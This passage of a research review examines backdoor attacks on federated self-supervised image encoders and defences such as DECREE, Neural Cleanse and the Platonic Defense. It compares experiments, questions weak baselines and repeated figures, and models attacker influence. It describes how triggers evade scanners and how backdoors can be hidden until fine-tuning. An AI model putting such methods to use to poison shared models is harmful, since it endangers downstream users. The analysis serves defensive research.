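Here $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, each of which is the share of a pixel that the trigger replaces, and $N$ is the number of pictures. The published formula defines the mask as the share of each pixel that stays, but minimising that would favour a trigger that covers the whole picture. Such a trigger makes all embeddings identical in any encoder, so only a small pattern is suspicious. The score is roughly the share of the picture that the trigger replaces. A 10 × 10 square on a 32 × 32 picture would score about 0.098, just under the threshold.

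Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. It missed three of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. It also distinguished backdoored from clean encoders when it used STL-10 images to scan encoders trained on CIFAR-10, so a server could use public images. Each scan took 15 to 20 seconds, or about three minutes for ten uploads.

These results may not carry over to a federation. For attacks that used an image as the target, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an ASR of at least 99%. Averaging weakens a backdoor, so the global encoder may be harder to judge than a malicious client's upload. Scanning the uploads would avoid this problem but conflict with secure aggregation.

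DECREE also assumes that the trigger is one fixed pattern that works on every picture. Feng and colleagues warn that the method may miss triggers spread across the whole image. When they designed an attack to evade DECREE, the encoder's score rose to 0.14, above the threshold, so the encoder escaped detection. But the ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, which is still dangerous.

Neural Cleanse, an older method from supervised learning, reconstructs a trigger for each class. For a classifier that recognizes 43 traffic signs, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier label every picture as the first sign, then repeats this for the other 42. If one sign needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target. The method expresses the difference as an anomaly index and flags values above 2.

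An encoder has no classes, so a tester must build a classifier on it before scanning for a backdoor, and the result can depend on which classifier they build. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor whose target was the digit one, then ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers that used the same encoder. The anomaly index was 2.18 for the house-number classifier, 1.23 for STL-10 and 1.49 for traffic signs. A user who scanned only the STL-10 classifier would have missed the backdoor, even though it endangered anyone using the encoder to read house numbers.

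### Searching pictures, and who could do it

Beatrix (2023) examines inputs instead of models. It compares a picture's features, including which of them respond together, with those of clean pictures, and flags the picture if they differ greatly. A downstream user could check every picture this way before classifying it.

PatchSearch and PoisonCAM look for poisoned pictures in the training set. PatchSearch cuts out suspicious regions and pastes them onto other pictures. If a region moves many of these pictures into a different cluster, it is probably a trigger. PoisonCAM covers parts of a picture and checks whether its cluster changes. The owner can then remove the suspicious pictures and train again.

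| Method | What it needs | Who could run it in a federation |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | the encoder and unlabelled pictures, which can be public | the server, a client or a downstream user |
| Neural Cleanse | a classifier that includes the target class, and pictures for its task | mainly a downstream user |
| Beatrix | clean pictures for comparison | a downstream user |
| PatchSearch, PoisonCAM | the training pictures and an encoder trained on them | a client, on its own pictures |

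PatchSearch and PoisonCAM could help an honest client that has downloaded poisoned pictures from the web. They offer little protection against a malicious client, which can skip the check, and neither stopped ADCA.

### Results on federated encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested DECREE and Neural Cleanse against BADFSS by having the server scan the uploaded encoders in each round and exclude those it flagged. They gave the server 1% to 15% of the training data, which a real server wouldn't have, and still found that the defences had only a limited effect. Wang and colleagues tested the two methods against HPE with the same range of data and report that HPE evaded both. Both papers plot the results without giving exact figures.

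Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention alignment makes triggered embeddings less alike, which would hide them from DECREE. But alignment also preserves the encoder's response to triggered images, so it isn't clear that it makes their embeddings less alike. Another possible reason DECREE misses the backdoor is that it requires an average similarity of 0.99, whereas a classifier can put triggered images in the target class even if their embeddings are fairly spread out.

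Wang and colleagues give figures for IPBA, which passed both tests in every case. Neural Cleanse flags values above 2, and DECREE flags values below 0.1.

| Encoder | Classifier | Neural Cleanse index | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 1.22 | 0.31 |
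| STL-10 | SVHN | 1.37 | 0.25 |

DECREE doesn't use a classifier, so the different scores for one training dataset presumably come from separate backdoors, each with a target taken from a different classifier's dataset.

IPBA's success against DECREE is unsurprising, because its trigger slightly changes the whole picture and varies between pictures. HPE's result is more worrying because its trigger is a small patch that works even at 3 × 3 pixels, and DECREE should be able to find that kind of trigger.

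The teams that designed the attacks ran all these tests, just as DECREE's own designers reported its near-perfect results. A useful control would be to plant BadEncoder's backdoor in a federation and scan for it with the same settings. Feng and colleagues used BadEncoder's published code for many of their backdoored encoders, and DECREE detected nearly all of them. If it missed BadEncoder in a federation too, the cause would be the federated setting rather than the design of the newer attacks. DECREE might do better against BAGEL and Qian et al.'s attack, because both move the embeddings of all triggered images towards that of a reference image.

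Wang and colleagues did include such a control when they tested Beatrix against HPE. Beatrix clearly separated BadEncoder's triggered pictures from clean ones, but HPE's triggered pictures partly overlapped with the clean ones. Beatrix should therefore still catch some of HPE's pictures, but the paper doesn't report how many.

Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier, may be more useful against HPE than the paper suggests. On triggered pictures, it clearly highlighted the trigger. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of how strongly HPE links the trigger to the target class, but it would also help someone investigating a suspicious picture. With IPBA, the highlighted areas looked much the same in clean and backdoored models.

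### Comparing a picture with other evidence: DeDe and the Platonic Defense

A downstream user can also check whether an embedding still matches the picture it came from. DeDe, which Hou, Li and Yao introduced in 2025, works much like DEFUSE. It trains a decoder to reconstruct each picture from its embedding and compares the result with the original.

DeDe did poorly in later tests. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that it rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures and was barely better than chance at ranking triggered pictures as more suspicious than clean ones. Their attack differs from those in FSSL, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, saw a similar problem with other attacks, which DeDe stopped only with the loss of most of the clean accuracy.

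The Platonic Defense, published in June 2026 by the same team as Noisy Alignment, compares the suspect encoder with encoders the user trusts. Its name comes from the hypothesis that large, well-trained encoders come to represent the world in similar ways. If two trusted encoders represent a picture as a ship and the suspect one represents it as a truck, the picture may contain a trigger.

Embeddings from different encoders aren't directly comparable, so the defence trains another network to translate them into a common form. It learns from clean, unlabelled pictures. Sometimes it receives embeddings that all belong to one picture, and sometimes the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different picture. With $K$ trusted encoders, the network calculates

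$$-E = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k) + \beta$$

where $h_s$ and $h_k$ are the translated embeddings from the suspect encoder and the $k$-th trusted one, and training sets the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A high energy $E$ indicates a mismatch.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, $\beta$ is −5 and there are two trusted encoders. A clean image of a ship with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 has an energy of −3.5. If the trigger reduces the similarities to 0.1 and 0.2, the energy rises to 3.5.

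Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matching embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted encoders' embeddings. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one embedding from the other. The proof assumes that a mismatched embedding comes from a different picture picked at random, but an attacker chooses the target and may try to keep the mismatch small.

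The defence can also correct an embedding. A second version of the network learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's embeddings, using the trusted embeddings as a guide. If an image of a ship contains the trigger, this network moves its embedding back towards one that fits a ship, and the classifier uses the corrected embedding.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a large encoder trained on ImageNet, with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders. Over seven attacks, including BadEncoder, CTRL and Noisy Alignment, the average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. The classifier's accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and its accuracy on clean pictures was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence.

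The defence can still work if one of the trusted encoders has a backdoor, depending on which one. In a harder test with four trusted encoders, the attack success rate was zero when none had a backdoor and when any single encoder other than SigLIP2 had one. A backdoor in SigLIP2 alone raised it to 25.7%, and backdoors in both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%.

The tests didn't include federated encoders, which may be less suitable. Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among large trained encoders but almost none among untrained ones. A ResNet-18 trained by a few clients on CIFAR-10 might agree with DINOv2 too little for a mismatch to stand out.

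The defence also depends on trusted public encoders that work well on the user's images. If DINOv2 works well on them, the user could build the classifier on DINOv2 instead of the suspect encoder. Trusted encoders would probably be least reliable on specialised images such as endoscopy images, where a federation is most useful.

### Can retraining remove the backdoor?

Knowledge distillation, on which SSLDefender relies, can repair a backdoored encoder. A new network trained only on the old one's outputs for clean pictures is unlikely to learn the old one's response to the trigger. MIMIC, another method for encoders, distils from a clean reference encoder and uses mutual information to select what to transfer.

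Distillation may not remove a backdoor completely. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) tried it on centrally trained models that sort pictures into groups without labels. Distilling with a small set of clean, unlabelled pictures substantially reduced the backdoor and restored much of the models' ability to group triggered pictures, but the trigger still had some influence. A server could try the same approach with public images, although the encoder's quality might fall if those images don't match the clients' images well.

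A downstream user with enough labelled pictures could instead fine-tune the whole encoder, which might overwrite the backdoor. Jin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They planted several backdoors in a ResNet-50, then fine-tuned it on RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The ASR of an attack called FAB fell from 97% to 22%. Earlier research found that the ASR of another attack, Latent, fell from 99% to zero when users fine-tuned every layer.

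However, Jin and colleagues also designed an attack that fine-tuning activates. The attacker simulates how users might fine-tune the encoder and looks for a trigger that works on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the expected task and the backdoor, and afterward trains it to stop responding to the trigger. On RESISC, the released encoder had an attack success rate of 0.01%, which rose to 87.05% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. Testing the encoder before fine-tuning would not have revealed the backdoor, even with the correct trigger.

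Updating only a small part of the network didn't prevent this either. In a single run with another encoder, the ASR was 54.98% after the user trained 2.54% of the weights.

The attacker needs to anticipate the task. When Jin and colleagues prepared an attack for house numbers but fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, the trigger switched only 0.04% of the digits to the target class, compared with 45.22% for house numbers. The attacker also needs control of the encoder shortly before its release. In a federation, a dishonest server would have this control, but a malicious client would find the attack harder because averaging and the other clients' training could disturb the final step that hides the backdoor.

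Labelled fine-tuning may considerably weaken BAGEL, BADFSS and the other FSSL attacks, since they make no such preparations for it. The evidence so far is indirect. HPE's ASR was still 96.13% after 100 rounds of benign training, but those rounds used the contrastive loss, which doesn't teach the encoder to tell classes apart. A direct test would be to fine-tune a federated encoder on different numbers of labelled pictures and measure the ASR each time.

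The order of repair and fine-tuning also matters. Jin and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, on their fine-tuned model. The ASR fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to 48%. MIMIC reduced the ASR to below 4% in every test, but further fine-tuning raised it again, to an average of 47% in the worst case. When they applied MIMIC after fine-tuning and used a truly clean reference encoder, the ASR was 0.33%, and more fine-tuning raised it only to 6.70%. It is therefore better to fine-tune first and repair afterwards, although a clean reference encoder may be hard to find for images that exist only inside the federation.

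## What the experiments have in common and how far they match a real federation

The six attack papers cover only a few kinds of federation, though the success rates they report look comparable. In all six, the server's default aggregation rule is plain averaging. The attacker fully controls the malicious clients' training and receives the global encoder like any other client, but doesn't know the benign clients' encoders or the server's defences. The table compares the main experiments.

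| Attack | Clients per round | Malicious share per round | Selection of malicious clients | Encoder's training data | Network and method | The attacker also needs | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 | 30% | always | STL-10 | ResNet-50, SimCLR | a reference image per target | FoolsGold, Clip & Noise |
| Qian et al. | 10 of 25 | 10–40% on average | random | CIFAR-10, STL-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, SimCLR | a reference image | seven older rules, EmInspector |
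| BADFSS | 5 of 5 | 20% | always | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | labels for some of its own images | Neural Cleanse, DECREE |
| IPBA | 5 of 5 | 20% | always | CIFAR-10, STL-10, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18, SimCLR | a target image and the augmentation settings | five older rules, EmInspector, five scanning tools |
| ADCA | 10 of 25 | 20% on average | random | CIFAR-10, STL-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, SimCLR | a reference image and contact between malicious clients | FLAME, FLTrust, EmInspector, PatchSearch, PoisonCAM |
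| HPE | 5 of 5 | 20% | always | CIFAR-10, STL-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 | ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | images of the target class | five older rules, EmInspector, four scanning tools |

Malicious clients usually supply about a fifth of each average, but some side experiments use a larger share. Zhang and colleagues plot results for BADFSS with one to five malicious clients in what appears to be the same five-client federation, so every client is malicious at the last point. Wang and colleagues describe a test of ADCA in which five of the ten clients are malicious, which is no longer a minority.

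The figures are also more reliable in some papers than in others. Huang and colleagues ran each BAGEL experiment ten times and report the average. The main tables of the other five papers give single values with no measure of spread, so a lead of two or three points in those tables means little.

### Why one loss scores 60% in some papers and 97% in another

BadEncoder does poorly as a baseline in several of these papers. Its ASR was 55% to 70% in the BADFSS paper, 62% to 71% in the ADCA paper and 60% to 78% in the HPE paper. Yet Qian and colleagues, who use nearly the same loss as BadEncoder, measured 96.89% on CIFAR-10 and 99.53% on STL-10 with 20% malicious clients. The ADCA paper's federation is almost identical to theirs. The table below gives the ASR for the six dataset pairs that three of the papers share.

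| Encoder → classifier | BadEncoder, ADCA paper | BadEncoder, HPE paper | Qian et al., HPE paper | Qian et al., own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 64.37% | 64.31% | 95.75% | 99.37% |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 62.78% | 62.35% | 91.35% | 98.12% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 70.95% | 70.31% | 88.34% | 96.87% |
| STL-10 → GTSRB | 65.94% | 65.94% | 77.93% | 81.66% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 65.96% | 78.39% | 84.32% | 99.15% |
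| CIFAR-100 → GTSRB | 61.53% | 65.36% | 89.37% | 99.97% |

The two middle columns narrow down the cause, because Wang and colleagues ran both attacks for the same comparison. The attack of Qian et al. beat BadEncoder by 20 points on average. If both attacks ran in the same federation, as the paper's description implies, the gap can't come from the number of clients, the share of malicious clients or the self-supervised method. It must come from how the researchers set up the two attacks.

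The experiments may differ in how much data they poison. Qian and colleagues put the trigger on all 2,000 images held by each of the five malicious clients, or 20% of CIFAR-10 in total. The HPE and BADFSS papers give a rate of 1%, or 500 images. The attack loss is an average over the triggered images, so using fewer of them doesn't reduce the backdoor's weight in training. It only gives the encoder fewer examples from which to learn to respond to the trigger on any picture.

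The attacks also differ in length. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the server picked each malicious client in about 12 of 30 rounds, and the client trained for ten passes each time, or about 120 in total. In the ADCA experiments, the server picked each malicious client in about ten of 25 rounds, and the client trained for three passes each time, or about 30 in total. The shorter training could explain part of BadEncoder's weakness in the ADCA paper, but ADCA itself reached 97% with the same number of passes.

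When the attack starts seems to matter less. Qian and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 encoder for 400 rounds, with three clients per round, before attacking it, and BAGEL's attack also began on a trained encoder. But when Qian and colleagues attacked early, the ASR still rose, though more slowly, and the 100 rounds in the BADFSS and HPE papers should be enough for it to rise.

Qian and colleagues also froze the encoder's batch normalisation layers during the attack. These layers subtract the current batch's average from each channel, divide by its spread, and store running averages for later use. Suppose a channel's average response is 2 on clean images and the trigger raises it to 3. The layer would then turn a response of 2 into zero in a clean batch and into a negative number in a triggered one. A malicious client that trains on triggered images could therefore upload stored averages that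 don't suit clean images. On CIFAR-10, freezing the layers made the ASR rise faster and last longer, though this result is only plotted, without exact numbers. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the BadEncoder baselines include this step.

Clean accuracy gives another clue. In the BADFSS paper, BadEncoder lowered it by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100, although one term of its loss is meant to prevent this. Perhaps BadEncoder compared its outputs on clean images with those of an encoder that no longer resembled the current global one. Attention alignment, which ties the upload to the current global encoder, recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. The HPE paper shows a different pattern. For the first pair in the table, clean accuracy was 67.36% under the attack of Qian et al. and 75.29% under BadEncoder. The attack of Qian et al. may have changed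 the encoder more in that experiment.

Differences in implementation are therefore the most likely cause, particularly frozen layers and the choice of clean encoder. Weak baselines make new attacks look better than they are. For the first pair in the table, HPE beat BadEncoder by 35 points but beat the attack of Qian et al. by less than four. The ADCA paper omits the whole-trigger version of the Qian et al. attack, which scored higher in its original paper than ADCA did on five of the six pairs, although the clients' data and the length of training were different.

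### Six papers from three groups

BADFSS, IPBA, ADCA and HPE all come from Yangzhou University, and Jiale Zhang co-wrote all four. IPBA's seven authors all worked on HPE too, and five of ADCA's six authors worked on both IPBA and HPE. BAGEL comes from a group at Guangzhou University, and EmInspector's first author works at Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

Related papers often share code and settings, but the Yangzhou papers also share numbers that separate experiments shouldn't produce. In the table above, each of the first four BadEncoder results in the ADCA paper is within 0.64 points of its counterpart in the HPE paper, although the two papers use different federations and training methods. In tests of uneven data, Wang and colleagues report no-attack ASRs of 11.72% and 5.28% for an IPBA encoder trained on Tiny ImageNet, and the HPE paper reports the same two values for ImageNet-100.

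BADFSS and HPE have the same attack success rate, 94.77%, on CIFAR-10 with uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$). A single match of this kind could be a coincidence.

It is also odd that, for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the ASR without an attack fell by about half when the data became uneven. It fell from 10.73% to 5.79% in the IPBA paper, from 10.62% to 5.59% in the ADCA paper and from 10.70% to 4.79% in the HPE paper. Accuracy fell by five to eight points at the same time, and it is not obvious why a less accurate classifier would put fewer images into the target class.

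The oldest method, which adapts BadEncoder's loss to a federation, has the best evidence from different groups. Huang et al. and Qian et al. each tried it, with different networks and training data, and both obtained strong backdoors. The Yangzhou group then repeated Qian et al.'s attack for the HPE paper and came within eight points of the original ASR on average over the six pairs. It is therefore safe to conclude that this loss can plant a backdoor when malicious clients supply a fifth or more of each average.

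The newer attacks have weaker support. The rankings of BADFSS, IPBA, ADCA and HPE, and the claims that they evade defences, come from experiments by the Yangzhou group that designed them. The other two groups published their papers before BADFSS, so they couldn't test any of these attacks.

### Phone networks: how often a small minority takes part

Zhang and colleagues motivate BADFSS with federations of phones, cars and smart speakers that have "thousands or even millions of users", but their main experiment has five clients. In a network of a million phones, 20% would be 200,000 devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that federations in production would contain a far smaller share of malicious clients than attack papers commonly assume. They focused mainly on untargeted attacks on supervised models, but taking over thousands of devices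 is just as hard for a backdoor attack.

A small minority also takes part less often. If a share $p$ of a very large pool is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, this is about 9.6%, or roughly one round in ten. The next table shows other cases and the 25-client federation for comparison, calculated on the assumption that all clients hold equal amounts of data.

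| Malicious share of all clients | Clients drawn per round | Rounds with a malicious client | Average malicious weight in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (5 of 25) | 10 | 94% | 21% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 0.16% |

If the server draws more clients each round, malicious ones appear more often but each has less weight, so their average influence over all rounds stays the same. In a 30-round attack like that of Qian et al., a 1% minority would take part in about three rounds if the server drew ten clients each time. In about one in 20 such attacks, the server would never pick a malicious client.

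In the tests closest to this, the malicious client attacked only every sixteenth round and supplied 1.25% of the average over all rounds. BADFSS and IPBA still reached 73% and 77% with CIFAR-10 encoders. Qian and colleagues measured only 56%, even though their malicious clients supplied 10% of the average, about eight times as much.

In the dilution model, these results imply very different rates at which benign training removes the backdoor. If a classifier responds to the trigger once the backdoor's strength exceeds 0.5, the BADFSS result requires a rate of at most about 1% per round, while the result of Qian et al., which is close to the tipping point, implies about 11%. With a 1% minority, the backdoor's strength would settle at about 0.50 at the first rate and 0.08 at the second. The model can't predict whether a 1% minority would succeed, because that depends almost entirely on how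 fast benign training erases the backdoor.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, may account for some of this difference. Qian and colleagues' benign clients used Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so it keeps changing weights noticeably even when gradients are small, as they tend to be late in training. The BADFSS, IPBA and HPE experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink along with the gradients. This may be partly why HPE's backdoor declined slowly after the malicious client left, and a federation that trains with Adam might erase the backdoor faster.

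Real networks also lose clients during a round. Huang and colleagues list differences in training speed and upload bandwidth as open issues for BAGEL. Such differences could help an attacker. If the server picks two malicious and eight benign phones, and four of the benign ones run out of battery or lose their connection, the malicious share rises from 20% to 33%.

### Hospitals: one member may be a fifth of the total

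A group of five hospitals looks much more like the experiments. Each member takes part in every round, and one malicious member is 20% of the federation, as in the main BADFSS, IPBA and HPE tests.

However, hospitals rarely have equal amounts of data, and FedAvg gives more weight to those with more. Suppose five hospitals hold 50,000, 20,000, 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000 images. The largest supplies half of every average, more than in any of the main experiments, while the smallest supplies 5%, less than in any of them. It is therefore hard to judge how much damage one hospital could do from the number of hospitals alone.

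The attacker would probably be different too. Hospitals in a research group know one another and usually sign agreements, so a hospital seems less likely to sabotage the encoder deliberately than an intruder on its training computer or a dishonest employee. An intruder who can change only the images is limited to data poisoning, which was much less effective than model poisoning in the federated tests. Someone who controls the training computer could run any of the six attacks except ADCA, which needs several malicious clients.

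The data in the experiments differ from what a federation of hospitals would use. The six papers use everyday objects, animals, traffic signs and house numbers, mostly as pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Medical images are larger, and the differences between classes can be subtle. CIFAR-100's many similar classes made the attack of Qian et al. less stable, so a backdoor that must imitate a particular diagnosis might also be harder to plant. On the other hand, a hospital carrying out the attack would already have images of that diagnosis.

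### Attacks and systems outside these experiments

All six papers study backdoors. An attacker who only wants to ruin the encoder has an easier task. The four supervised attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by 19 to 26 points, although they weren't designed to.

Untargeted damage may be harder to notice in FSSL than in supervised learning, because a server without labels can't measure accuracy. The training loss is a poor substitute, since it can reach its minimum even when the encoder is useless, as it did in SimSiam without the stop-gradient. To detect the damage, a server would need at least a small labelled dataset, or a check on how varied the embeddings are.

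The six papers also don't test their attacks on FedEMA or L-DAWA, which change how clients and server combine encoders. FedEMA might weaken a backdoor. In the dilution model, with a malicious share of 20% and benign training that erases 10% of the backdoor per round, the backdoor settles at a strength of 0.71 under FedAvg. If each benign client instead mixes 70% of its own encoder with 30% of the global one, as FedEMA clients do at first, the backdoor settles at 0.48. The benefit would shrink as the clients' encoders grew more alike and each client took more from the global one.

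L-DAWA might slightly help an attacker whose encoder stays close to the previous global encoder. If the malicious encoder has a similarity of 1.0 to that global encoder and four benign encoders each have 0.9, the malicious share of the total weight rises from 20% to 21.7%. This increase is too small to matter much, but it would be larger in layers where the benign clients' encoders differ strongly.

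Federations whose clients use different architectures could be more resistant. In Hetero-SSFL, clients learn from each other only through similarities between public images. If four honest clients report a similarity of 0.2 between a ship and a truck and a malicious client reports 1.0, the average rises only to 0.36, provided the server limits similarities to the cosine range of -1 to 1. The malicious client could distort how other clients' encoders represent ordinary ships and trucks, but it has no direct way to train them to respond to its trigger, because the public images don't contain it. FedMKD's server trains the global encoder on the clients' outputs for public images, which resembles the distillation that researchers use to remove backdoors. A backdoor in an encoder that behaves normally on clean images might therefore fail to reach the global encoder. Both designs lose this protection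 if an attacker can add triggered pictures to the public dataset.

The experiments provide limited evidence about larger encoders, and little about encoders on the scale of DINOv2. BAGEL used ResNet-50, and the IPBA, ADCA and HPE papers each include a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. HPE's ASR stayed above 96% with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the transformer. Vision transformers normally don't have batch-normalisation layers, so freezing them can't be essential to every attack. However, Qian and colleagues observed that the ASR rose more slowly in larger ResNets, and the benign clients' datasets contained at most about 130,000 images.

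Finally, all the experiments use images, although clients have also used FSSL to train encoders for radio signals, and researchers have proposed it for audio, video and sensor readings. The alignment loss needs only embeddings, so it could apply to any of these. The trigger is harder to adapt, because each kind of data has its own augmentations. A short tone in an audio recording, for example, would have to survive cropping in time and added noise, much as a white square in an image must survive cropping and blur.
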